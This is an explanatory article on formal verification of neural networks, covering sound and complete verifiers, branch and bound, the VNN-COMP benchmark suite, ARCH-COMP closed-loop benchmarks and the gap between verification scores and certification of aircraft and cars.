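# Standard benchmarks for neural network verification and for certifying automated driving

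## What is verified, and what a benchmark is for

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set, or to find an input on which it fails. The programs that attempt this, called verifiers, matter most for networks that help steer aircraft or cars, where a wrong output can kill someone. Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, and on a handful of standard networks, the best known of which come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In automated driving, "benchmark" usually means a large collection of driving scenes on which a system has to perform well. The two kinds of benchmark support different conclusions, and an authority approving an aircraft or a car needs more than either provides.

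### Networks, properties and instances

The networks needed here are feed-forward, meaning that numbers pass through a series of layers from input to output. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies an activation function to each result. Layer *i* computes z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i), where σ is the activation function and training has fixed the weights W_i and the biases b_i. The usual activation function in this literature is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x). A ReLU is called active when its input is positive and passes through unchanged, and inactive when its input is negative and the output is zero. Because each ReLU is linear on either side of zero, the whole network is piecewise linear, a property that exact verification relies on. The input space divides into regions, and within each region the network computes a single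 affine function, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

A property consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) writes it as x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y, meaning that whenever the input x lies in the set X, the network's output f(x) must lie in Y. A counterexample is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. For an image classifier, the standard property is local robustness, where X contains every image that differs from a given picture by at most ε in any pixel, and Y contains every output in which the correct label scores highest. For a controller, the property can look more like an ordinary safety rule. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from collision avoidance,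 where if the intruder is straight ahead and heading towards the aircraft, the network must not rate a strong left or a strong right turn as the worst of its options.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance as a network, a property and a time limit. The time limit is part of the definition because many verifiers would eventually reach an answer without one. Verifiers search for a counterexample, so "SAT" (satisfiable) in the results tables means that one exists and the property is false, while "UNSAT" means that the property holds.

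### Testing points and proving statements

People usually evaluate a trained network by running it on examples it did not see in training and counting the errors. But a property must hold for a whole set of inputs, usually an infinite one, so testing individual inputs cannot cover them all. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra on this limit: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs".

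Cleverer testing helps only to disprove a property. An adversarial attack searches for an input that breaks the property, and if it finds one, anyone can confirm the violation by running the network on that input. If the attack finds nothing, the property may hold or the attack may have been too weak, and Brix and colleagues warn against treating a failed attack as proof that the property holds.

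### A network small enough to verify by hand

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) give a small example in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*. An unmanned aircraft carries a network with two inputs, the distance x to an intruder and the angle y from which the intruder approaches. One hidden unit computes ReLU(2x + 3y) and the other computes ReLU(x + y). The output, a steering angle, is the first minus the second. The property to verify is that the steering angle is at most 20 whenever x is between 4 and 6 and y is between 1 and 5.

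Interval arithmetic replaces every number in the calculation with a range. On this rectangle, 2x + 3y ranges from 8 + 3 = 11 to 12 + 15 = 27, and x + y ranges from 5 to 11. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. Subtracting the smallest value of the second unit from the largest value of the first gives an upper bound on the output of 27 − 5 = 22. Subtracting the largest value of the second from the smallest value of the first gives a lower bound of 11 − 11 = 0. The upper bound of 22 is too high to prove the property.

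The property is still true. The output equals x + 2y, which ranges from 6 to 16. The interval arithmetic bound is too loose because it does not account for both units taking the same inputs. The first unit reaches 27 only at x = 6 and y = 5, and the second falls to 5 only at x = 4 and y = 1, so no input produces both values.

We now cut the range of y in half at 3 and repeat the arithmetic on each piece. The table also gives the result of cutting x instead.

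| Region | 2x + 3y | x + y | Computed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rectangle | 11 to 27 | 5 to 11 | 0 to 22 |
| y from 1 to 3 | 11 to 21 | 5 to 9 | 2 to 16 |
| y from 3 to 5 | 17 to 27 | 7 to 11 | 6 to 20 |
| x from 4 to 5 | 11 to 25 | 5 to 10 | 1 to 20 |
| x from 5 to 6 | 13 to 27 | 6 to 11 | 2 to 21 |

If we cut y, the output cannot exceed 20 on either half. The two halves cover the whole rectangle, so the property holds at every one of its infinitely many points. Cutting x instead leaves one half with an upper bound of 21, and that half needs more work. Because the choice of cut matters, ReluVal, a verifier built by Wang and colleagues, uses gradients to pick the input with the most influence on the output (here y, which has twice the weight of x in x + 2y).

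A second solution is to compute tighter bounds. ReluVal carries the formulas 2x + 3y and x + y forward instead of numbers, subtracts one from the other, and gets 6 to 16 without any cut. This works as long as the sign of each ReLU's input is certain. Otherwise, ReluVal has to go back to plain numbers at that unit and loses some precision. Tighter methods generally take more computing time. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes plain intervals as the fastest and loosest of the main choices.

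### Sound, complete, and branch and bound

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven. Interval arithmetic is sound because the range it computes always contains the true one, though it can be too wide, as it was with 22. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it can prove or disprove the property in every instance of its class. One pass of interval arithmetic over the whole rectangle is not complete, because it leaves this instance undecided, and the verifier should report "unknown". Reporting a violation because 22 exceeds 20 would be wrong, since no input produces 22.

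Repeated splitting turns an incomplete method into a complete one, and the general procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of unresolved regions. It takes one, computes a bound, and removes the region if the bound proves the property there. If it finds an input in the region that violates the property, it stops and returns that input. Otherwise it splits the region and adds the pieces to the list. If the list becomes empty, the property holds. Bunel and colleagues showed that several verifiers that looked different, including the influential early verifier Reluplex, were all versions of this procedure with different choices of what to bound, where to split and which region to take next. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports that most modern verifiers still follow it.

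A verifier can also split on a ReLU instead of an input, with one branch assuming that the unit is active and the other that it is inactive. The steering example cannot show the benefit because its ReLUs never change state, but those in a toy network from Bunel and colleagues do. The network's output is −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), both inputs range from −2 to 2, and the task is to prove that the output stays above −5. Interval bounds allow each ReLU to reach 4, which gives a lower bound of −8. Halving the range of x₁ raises the bound to −6, which is still too low. Halving the range of x₂ in both branches then raises it to −4, which completes the proof. Splitting on the sign of x₁ + x₂ proves the same bound with a single split, because in each branch one ReLU is zero and the other is at most 4.

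Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. An image has too many pixels to split one by one, so verifiers for image networks mostly split ReLUs. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on large ones, according to its developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The two methods also give slightly different guarantees. Once a verifier has split every undecided ReLU, each remaining piece is a linear problem that it can solve exactly. Input splitting works with any activation function, but *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) attributes only "δ-completeness" to it, meaning completeness up to a small chosen tolerance.

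### Why complete verification is hard

Every undecided ReLU doubles the number of cases, so N of them give up to 2^N. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tests its verifier on networks with 300 ReLUs each, which give up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, cases. No verifier checks them all. Good bounds show that many ReLUs are always active or always inactive in the region being checked, and these ReLUs need no split, as *Learning to Split* (2025) explains.

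No known method avoids this problem in general, though. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but no known method always finds one or rules one out in time polynomial in the size of the network, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in the original proof. One flaw was that it set no limit on how many digits a counterexample might need, so it did not establish that checking is quick. They repaired the proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. They also showed that it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, which agrees with the doubling argument that the difficulty comes from the number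 of ReLUs.

These are worst cases, and actual instances vary widely. In experiments by Bunel and colleagues, verification was slower with more inputs, wider layers and narrower margins. A property that only just holds is harder to verify than one that holds or fails by a wide margin. Benchmark designers can therefore make a benchmark harder by moving the thresholds, without changing the networks.

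### Three things people call a benchmark

A verification benchmark is a set of related instances used to rank verifiers. For example, it might consist of one image classifier and 100 pictures, with a robustness threshold and a time limit for each picture. A high score means that a tool settled many of these instances in the time allowed on the hardware provided, which is decent evidence that it will cope with similar networks. The score is no evidence that the networks themselves are any good. VNN-COMP awards the same points for a correct counterexample as for a correct proof, so a benchmark made up entirely of dangerous networks could still be used to rank verifiers.

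Ladner and colleagues note that the correct result for an instance in such a benchmark is generally unknown in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce the input that causes it. This rule is sensible, but a false "proven" result goes undetected if no other tool finds a counterexample.

A test dataset is a collection of labelled examples or scenarios used to rank trained models. It can show how often a model errs on inputs like those in the collection, but not what the model does between those inputs or in conditions that nobody recorded. The same data can serve as both a test dataset and a verification benchmark. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, began as a test dataset, and Wang and colleagues took 5,000 of its test images as starting points for verification. They proved their network robust around 39.4% of these images, for changes of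 at most 5 in any pixel. This figure measures proven robustness rather than accuracy, so a network could label nearly every MNIST image correctly and still score low on it. The figure also does not cover digits that look unlike the chosen 5,000.

Certification evidence is used to decide whether to approve a system, not to rank it against others. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) defines certification as a third party's written assurance that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. The best model on a leaderboard may still be too dangerous to approve, and one with an unremarkable score may pass. Established software standards, such as DO-178C for aircraft and ISO 26262 for road vehicles, assume that a person wrote the program's rules. A trained network gets its rules from data, so Tambon and colleagues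 argue that the specification has to cover the data and the training as well. In 2021 they found no method for certifying machine learning in this sense.

A proof can still be part of the evidence. The US Federal Aviation Administration has proposed judging a system by three "overarching properties": intent (the specified behaviour is what people want), correctness (the system does what the specification requires) and acceptability (anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm). A verifier can help establish correctness, one specified property at a time, but it cannot show whether that property was the right one to require. Even the evidence for correctness has a small gap, because many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers while the installed network computes with rounded ones.

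The larger gap is that verifying a network's output does not verify its consequences. VNN-COMP checks networks in open loop, one output at a time. In closed loop, the network's outputs steer a vehicle, and the vehicle's new position becomes the next input. The hand-worked proof guarantees a steering angle of at most 20, but it does not establish that an aircraft steered this way misses the intruder, which is what an aviation authority would want to know.

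Test datasets can come closer to answering that question, since an engineer can run a complete vehicle through recorded or simulated scenarios and see whether it crashes. But the result covers only those scenarios. Before it counts as evidence, someone must argue that they represent the roads, weather and traffic in which the vehicle will drive, and that there are enough of them.

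## The networks and datasets used to compare verifiers

In VNN-COMP 2026, the verifier PyRAT proved 15 of 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It proved none of the 80 properties of a quadrotor controller with 275 parameters, although two other verifiers each proved 68 of them and refuted the other 12. A network's size is evidently a poor guide to what a benchmark tests. Anyone choosing a benchmark needs to know what its networks do, what the properties require and how the proposers picked the instances.

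### From five benchmarks to thirty

The first VNN-COMP, in 2020, had five benchmarks, which Brix and colleagues list as ACAS Xu, two sets of fully connected networks for MNIST, and two sets of convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives every input, while a convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at each position in the image. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes. The largest network in 2020 had 855,600 parameters.

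*The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) reports eight scored benchmarks. The organisers required networks in ONNX format and properties in VNN-LIB format, so every tool could start from the same input. One benchmark covered database indexing, which extended the set beyond images and control. The 2022 competition had 12 scored benchmarks, one of which included a network with 138 million parameters. Kaulen and colleagues counted 25 benchmarks in 2025, and Ladner and colleagues counted 30 in 2026, with 553 networks and 3,618 instances.

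Of those 30 benchmarks, 24 are in the regular track because at least half of the participating teams voted for them. The other six had fewer votes and form the extended track. Ladner and colleagues label some benchmarks inconsistently. For example, they call VGGNet16 "extended" in their overview of architectures, but they counted and scored it in the regular track.

The set is less varied than its totals suggest. Three benchmarks (MetaRoom, SAT ReLU and Relusplitter) supply 304 of the 553 networks, and one text benchmark supplies 1,080 of the 3,618 instances. The largest network with a published parameter count is still the one from 2022. Since then, the set has grown mostly in its range of tasks, which now includes text, malware, power grids and safety certificates for controllers.

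### Image classifiers under pixel changes

The oldest family of benchmarks tests local robustness. In the 2026 set, MNIST appears mainly in the CORA benchmark, proposed by the developers of the CORA verifier at the Technical University of Munich. It has nine networks, each with seven layers of 250 ReLUs. Three were trained on MNIST, three on CIFAR-10 and three on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Each dataset has one network from each of the same three training methods, two of which are meant to make verification easier. The MNIST networks have 784 inputs and 575,000 parameters, and the others have 3,072 inputs and 1.1 million parameters.

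The proposers wanted to reward speed, so the 180 instances have an average time limit of only 30 seconds. The best verifiers settled 152 of them, 127 by finding a valid counterexample and only 25 by proving the property, so a tool that was good at finding counterexamples but could not prove anything would have done well.

CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are much better tests of a verifier's ability to prove properties. Both come from the α,β-CROWN team, whose verifier combines fast bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. Both use residual networks, in which shortcuts carry numbers past some of the layers. CIFAR-100 has pictures the same size as CIFAR-10's but 100 classes. Its two networks have 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, and each takes 3,072 inputs. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and one network with 3.6 million parameters. Ladner and colleagues describe its pictures as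 64 pixels square but list 9,408 inputs, which would fit pictures 56 pixels square, so the input size is worth checking in the file.

The team drew test images at random and discarded those that CROWN, a simple bounding method, could prove robust. CROWN passes linear bounds through the network without splitting. For CIFAR-100, the team also kept a share of images with known counterexamples, about 18%, to catch verifiers that report false proofs. Each instance has a time limit of 100 seconds. The best verifier settled 160 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, and the best on TinyImageNet settled 178 of 200.

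The VGGNet16 benchmark uses a network with 138 million parameters that takes 150,528 input values and classifies pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University proposed it to encourage work on verifying larger networks. He picked images and pixels at random, and the properties cover changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. The benchmark has only 18 instances, and α,β-CROWN proved all of them in 2026.

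The ViT benchmark has two vision transformers, which are the smallest networks in this family and the hardest to interpret. They divide a picture into patches and compute how much weight each patch should give to the others. This computation multiplies variables together and uses exponentials, so the networks are not piecewise linear. To make verification feasible, the proposers reduced the networks to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and the reduced networks label only about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The property allows a change of 1/255 of the brightness range. For each network, the proposers removed images that a strong attack could break or that simple bounds could verify, then kept 100 of the rest at random.

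ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 of these properties as true, while the next best tool proved 123. The competition cannot show whether ACT was right, because the benchmark excludes most of the breakable images and a counterexample is therefore unlikely to expose a false proof. The benchmark's proposers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. Ladner and colleagues also counted ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect or missing a valid counterexample. ACT's 77 extra proofs need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them.

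The Challenging Certified Training benchmark contains six convolutional networks trained specifically to be provable. The best verifier settled only 38 of its 60 instances, partly because the proposer deliberately included instances that α,β-CROWN had already failed to finish.

### Controllers and safety certificates

A controller usually has far fewer inputs than an image classifier, but the property being verified has to cover a much larger part of its input space. LinearizeNN is an intermediate case. Its network steers a taxiing aircraft from camera pictures, and the set of all pictures the camera might take is hard to specify. The controller's developers therefore put an image generator in front of it. The combined network has 203,000 parameters and four inputs, which are the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in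 the surroundings. It generates the picture internally and outputs a steering command.

The property requires the command f(x) to stay within a band around a linear formula, Ax + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + U, where L and U set the band's edges. If the property holds, an engineer analyzing the aircraft's motion can replace the network with the formula and treat the difference between them as noise. VNN-LIB could not express constraints between outputs and inputs at the time, so the proposers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer.

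Nine verifiers settled all 60 LinearizeNN instances in 2026, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes between good tools. One of the nine was SobolBox, which samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs. Its developer describes its "property holds" answers as high-confidence but unsound, so a tool can get a full score on this benchmark without proving that any property holds.

Cersyve tests safety certificates. A certificate is a function that marks some states of a system as safe. Every marked state must satisfy the safety constraint, such as a limit on position, and one step of the controlled system from any marked state must lead to another marked state. The second requirement is called forward invariance. It ensures that no sequence of steps starting from a marked state leaves the marked set, so a proof about one step covers the whole future of the system.

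VNN-COMP works in open loop, so each cersyve network combines the system's dynamics, the control policy and the certificate. The networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. The input set is the entire bounded state space rather than a small neighbourhood of one example. The proposal describes nine control tasks with two networks each, one before and one after fine-tuning, but the 2026 competition counted only 12 networks, with one instance each. Three verifiers settled all 12 instances, six as true and six as false.

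LSNC-ReLU uses a related argument to prove stability. A Lyapunov function gives each state a number, rather like an energy. If this number always falls as the system moves through a region around the target, the system settles at the target. The benchmark applies this to a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, using a model with six inputs and 275 parameters. Each of the 80 properties covers a randomly chosen ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, where V is the Lyapunov function.

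The proposers replaced the quadrotor's true equations of motion with a small ReLU network that approximates them, to keep everything piecewise linear. A proof therefore applies to the approximation, and proving that the real quadrotor is stable would also require bounding the approximation error.

### Databases, power grids, text and malware

NN4Sys collects networks that could replace parts of ordinary computer systems. Two predict where a record is in a database, four estimate how many records a query will return, and five set the quality of a video stream. The networks have between 33,000 and 37 million parameters and up to 308 inputs. Some properties limit the prediction error. Others require monotonicity, meaning that a larger input must give a larger output. A verifier has to compare two runs of the network to prove monotonicity.

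α,β-CROWN proved all 194 NN4Sys instances in 2026. No verifier found a counterexample to any of them, and Brix and colleagues warn that a benchmark without counterexamples cannot expose false proofs. NN4Sys also simplifies the systems that it represents. A real learned index uses a tree of networks, in which one network's prediction selects the next, and verifiers had trouble with this switch. The proposers trained one larger network to do the whole job instead.

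Ml4acopf is a benchmark from electric power, where grid operators repeatedly solve an optimisation problem to decide how much each generator should produce. A network can predict the solution much faster, but the prediction may break physical limits. The benchmark covers constraints on power balance at each node, transmission line heating, generator output and voltage. Its nine networks have 4,000 to 680,000 parameters and 22 to 402 inputs.

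Checking these constraints requires sines, cosines and squares, which VNN-LIB could not express. The proposers therefore built the constraint formulas into the network as a second stage after the predictor, so the combined network outputs the size of the violation. They started from a pattern of electricity demand with a known valid solution, allowed the demand to vary, and adjusted the range and the permitted violation until a simple attack found no counterexamples. Verifiers still found counterexamples in six of the 69 instances. The best tool proved another 62 and left one undecided.

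SafeNLP adds text classification to the competition. One of its two datasets contains users' questions about whether a chatbot is human, and the other contains medical queries. The language model Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the proposers reduce to 30. A small network with 128 hidden units then classifies the sentence from these 30 numbers. The proposers changed letters and words and rephrased whole sentences without changing the meaning, then found the smallest box containing the results in the 30-dimensional space. The task is to prove that the network assigns the same, correct class to every point in the box.

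Two verifiers settled all 1,080 randomly chosen boxes within the limit of 20 seconds each, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. A counterexample is a point that fools the classifier, but it may not correspond to a sentence that anyone could write, because most points in a box do not come from any of the rephrased sentences. A proof is more useful, because it covers all the rephrasings that the proposers generated and everything between them.

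Malbeware has three convolutional networks that classify malware, with 102,000 to 1.5 million parameters and about 4,000 inputs. The organisers of the 2026 competition had not received a description from the benchmark's proposers, so the competition report does not document what its properties mean or how its 150 instances were chosen. That alone is a reason to prefer another benchmark for a published comparison.

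### Distortions from a generator and a moving camera

Independent changes to every pixel are easy to specify but rare in practice. When an object leans, the light fades or the camera moves, many pixels change together. Dist_shift represents these changes with a generator, much as LinearizeNN does. A generative network takes an MNIST digit and a short code for the distortion, here a sideways slant, and draws the slanted digit, which a classifier then labels. The combined networks have 342,000 to 855,000 parameters and 792 inputs, of which 784 describe the original digit and stay fixed.

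The property covers all distortion codes within a set distance of an average slant for that digit. Six verifiers settled all 72 instances, finding 64 true and eight false. The guarantee covers a more realistic kind of change than a pixel bound does, but only for slants that the generator can draw. If the generator draws them badly, the guarantee may not hold for real slanted digits.

MetaRoom uses dense point clouds scanned from indoor scenes, rather than a learned generator, to compute what a camera would see as it moved slightly forwards or turned. The benchmark gives the lowest and highest value of each pixel over the whole movement, and the verifier has to prove that the label (one of 20 objects) stays the same for every picture within those limits. The networks are convolutional, with four or six layers, 466,000 to 7.4 million parameters and 5,376 inputs.

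Treating the pixels separately makes the problem fit the standard format, but it allows pictures that no camera position would produce. A counterexample may therefore be artificial, although a proof is still valid for the real movement. Three verifiers settled 99 of the 100 instances. But the movements are extremely small, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or 0.00025 of a degree of rotation. A robot's camera vibrates more than that, so these results provide very little evidence about robots yet.

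Another benchmark, cGAN, involves generated pictures of a vehicle ahead, and three more cover traffic-sign recognition, object detection and cruise control. These benchmarks are more relevant to driving than to the general comparison of verifiers. Two benchmarks from Collins Aerospace are similarly more relevant to aircraft certification.

### Why the largest network was not the hardest

The table compares benchmarks by size and by the number of instances that the best verifier settled in 2026. The last column shows results for SuperSimple, a minimal verifier that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote as a baseline. It runs an attack, then tries to prove the property with bounds alone, without splitting the problem into subproblems.

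| Benchmark | Parameters (largest network) | Inputs | Instances | Settled by best verifier | Settled by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| NN4Sys | 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 | 194 | 26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 178 | 35 |
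| Malbeware | 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 | 150 | 149 |
| CORA | 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 152 | 147 |
| SafeNLP | about 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 823 |
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

VGGNet16 has 36 times as many parameters as the larger CIFAR-100 network, yet the best verifier settled every VGGNet16 instance and left 40 CIFAR-100 instances unsettled. Network size is only one source of difficulty. Some VGGNet16 properties change only one pixel, which probably leaves most of the ReLUs in a known state. Verifiers also get an average of 20 minutes per VGGNet16 instance, compared with 100 seconds for CIFAR-100, and nobody removed the easy VGGNet16 instances. A verifier still needs enough memory to load the network and compute its bounds, and most of the 2026 tools settled no VGGNet16 instances.

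The networks in TLL Verify Bench have only two inputs. These "two-level lattice" networks combine simple linear functions by taking minima and maxima, and the benchmark's proposer generated them at random. In the standard format they become huge networks with mostly zero weights. A verifier that splits the input region only has to divide a square, however many parameters the network has, and five tools settled all 32 instances.

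SuperSimple settled all but one of the malbeware instances. By Kaulen's criterion, a benchmark on which such a simple method does this well is largely solved and can no longer measure progress. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, SuperSimple found counterexamples but completed no proofs. This is expected because the proposers had removed the images that CROWN could handle, and SuperSimple relies on CROWN and an improved version of it.

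Many of the benchmarks have few hard instances left. In 19 of the 30, at least one verifier solved every instance, and ViT would be the 20th if ACT's proofs are correct. Brix and colleagues described the same problem with a CIFAR-10 benchmark from 2020, which the organisers kept for later years to track progress. It soon had too few unsolved instances to show any improvement. A saturated benchmark is still useful for finding bugs and comparing running times, but a new verifier's full score on it is weak evidence of an advance.

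The filtering also limits what readers can conclude about the networks. α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 127 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances (63.5%), but the proposers had already discarded the pictures with easy proofs, so the networks could be robust on a much higher share of all pictures. Estimating that share would require running the verifier on an unfiltered random sample. Filtering is reasonable when the aim is to rank verifiers, and Brix and colleagues advise proposers to avoid both instances that every tool can solve and instances that none can.

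### ARCH-COMP and the closed loop

With Cersyve and LSNC-ReLU, a verifier checks a single step, and conclusions about the system's motion follow from that check. In ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" on verifying physical systems, the tools instead track the motion over time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's category for neural network controllers, which had 12 benchmarks and four tools in 2026: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The organisers do not rank the tools.

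Each benchmark combines a neural network controller with differential equations, ẋ = f(x, u), where x is the system's state and u is the controller's command. At fixed intervals the network reads the state and issues a command, which stays constant until the next reading. A verifier starts from a box of possible initial states. It computes a set containing every command the network could give, then a set containing every state the system could reach before the next reading, and repeats. The property to be verified may require the system to avoid a region, reach one, or stay inside one.

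Each computed set is slightly too large, and the excess carries over into the next round. In a benchmark where one spacecraft docks with another, CORA's simulations looked stable, but its computed set grew until it was useless. No tool has solved this benchmark. JuliaReach could prove the safety rule only after halving the range of initial speeds. The rule is a speed limit that rises with the distance between the spacecraft, so the boundary of the safe region is curved.

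The other systems include pendulums, a pole balanced on a cart, a robot that avoids an obstacle, an aeroplane and a quadrotor. One benchmark concerns cruise control, and another, VerticalCAS, is a closed-loop relative of ACAS Xu. All the networks are small by VNN-COMP standards, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, but verification can still take a long time. For the quadrotor, which has to climb to a set height and stay there, CORA needed 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach divided the initial states into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only when each initial range was a hundredth as wide.

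The robot benchmark has two controllers with the same architecture, two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The developers trained one of them on sets of states instead of single states to make it more robust. CORA verified the robust controller in 2.3 seconds and the standard one in 412 seconds, so the change in training alone made verification about 180 times faster.

Verifiers reached different results for the same pendulum and neural network controller because they modeled the controller's timing differently. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the controller brings the single pendulum into the required range in time. Immrax found a violation because it cannot represent a controller that reads the state at intervals, and instead assumes that the network responds continuously. Reports of closed-loop results therefore need to include the controller's timing as well as its weights.

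Sasaki and colleagues reused all 12 benchmarks from 2025, and the set of verified, falsified and unknown results hardly changed. ARCH-COMP also lacks an equivalent of VNN-LIB. Its properties are in a plain text file, and each team has to translate them for its own tool, which takes work and means that teams may verify slightly different properties.

### Choosing a benchmark

Most comparisons need more than one benchmark, preferably including both true and false properties and some instances that current tools cannot settle. The table is organized by the question a user wants to answer about a verifier.

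| Question | Benchmark | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Can it prove pixel robustness when simple bounds fail? | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | The share proven does not estimate the network's overall robustness |
| Can it handle a very large network? | VGGNet16 | Only 18 instances, with no known counterexamples |
| Can it handle transformers? | ViT | A false proof may go unnoticed |
| Can it verify networks trained to be provable? | Challenging Certified Training | The selection favours instances that α,β-CROWN found slow |
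| How much can it settle in about 30 seconds? | CORA | Most settled instances are counterexamples |
| Can it cover a controller's whole state space? | Cersyve | Only 12 instances |
| Can it prove that a controller is stable? | LSNC-ReLU | A network stands in for the real dynamics |
| Can it handle sines, cosines and squares? | Ml4acopf | The best tool left only one instance open |
| Can it prove that larger inputs give larger outputs? | NN4Sys | No known counterexamples |
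| Can it verify a text classifier? | SafeNLP | A counterexample may not match any sentence |
| Can it handle changes that affect many pixels together? | Dist_shift, MetaRoom | Depends on the generator, or covers only tiny movements |
| How does it compare with older verifiers on a small controller? | ACAS Xu | Three tools settled every instance in 2026 |
| Does it ever report a false proof? | SoundnessBench, SAT ReLU | Artificial problems |
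| Can it prove that a system stays safe as it moves? | ARCH-COMP | Small networks and no standard format for properties |

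## Running and scoring a comparison of verifiers

Anyone comparing verifiers can copy most of the procedure from VNN-COMP. The organisers publish the instances, the scoring scripts and every tool's results, and in 2026 they also released the evaluation platform. The 2026 results show how a comparison with sensible rules can still mislead.

### From the rules to the final run

Under the schedule in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026), the organisers would fix the rules by 1 May, collect new benchmarks by 8 May, hold a vote on them on 29 May, and start running the finished tools on 30 June. The runs started about two weeks late. Eleven teams had entered 13 tools by mid-July, and the organisers presented the results in Lisbon on 24 July.

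A benchmark proposer supplies networks as ONNX files, properties as VNN-LIB files, and a time limit for each instance. On its website, VNN-COMP also asks proposers for "seed-based instance generation", meaning a program that produces a new set of instances from a number. This makes it harder for teams to tune their tools to the exact test instances, except on benchmarks like ACAS Xu, whose ten properties never change.

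The teams then vote to sort the benchmarks into the regular and extended tracks. So the competitors largely choose what they are tested on, and each team has a reason to vote for networks that its tool can read. In 2026, only six of the 13 tools appeared in the extended track's ranking.

Tool authors choose their tool's settings and write scripts that install it, prepare an instance and run it. They also pick one of three Amazon cloud machines of roughly equal cost, and the organisers run the tool on it. One machine has 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor (GPU), one has 32 and a GPU with 24 GB of memory, and one has 8 and an older GPU with 16 GB. Ten tools ran on the 32-processor machine and three (nnenum, SobolBox and SuperSimple) on the one without a GPU. Equal cost is a fair basis for someone who has to pay for the computing, but part of the difference between two tools' results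 may come from the hardware.

The time limits for all instances in a benchmark may total at most six hours. ACAS Xu stays within this cap, with 186 instances of 116 seconds each. But Ladner and colleagues list 15 hours for LinearizeNN and 11.5 for Ml4acopf in their table of benchmarks, and they do not explain the exceptions. The cap would reduce the average limit per instance from 15 minutes to 6 for LinearizeNN and from 10 minutes to about 5 for Ml4acopf. The results on these two benchmarks are therefore a little more favorable to the verifiers than they would be under the cap.

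Some tools also take a while to start, so the organisers measure the delay on tiny networks and adjust the time limits to compensate. The delay ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT. Without the adjustment, starting ACT would have used more than half of the 20-second limit on every SafeNLP instance.

### Writing a property in VNN-LIB

A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample. Take the small steering network from the hand-worked proof, where the angle had to stay at or below 20 for every distance from 4 to 6 and every approach angle from 1 to 5. In version 1.0 of the format, the property looks like this:

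```
(assert (>= X0 4.0))
(assert (<= X0 6.0))
(assert (>= X1 1.0))
(assert (<= X1 5.0))
(assert (> Y0 20.0))
```

X0 and X1 are the inputs, Y0 is the output, and each comparison sign comes before the two things it compares. The verifier looks for numbers that satisfy all five lines. There are none, so the right answer is UNSAT and the property holds. For an image classifier, the last line becomes a list of alternatives joined by "or", one for each wrong class that might score highest.

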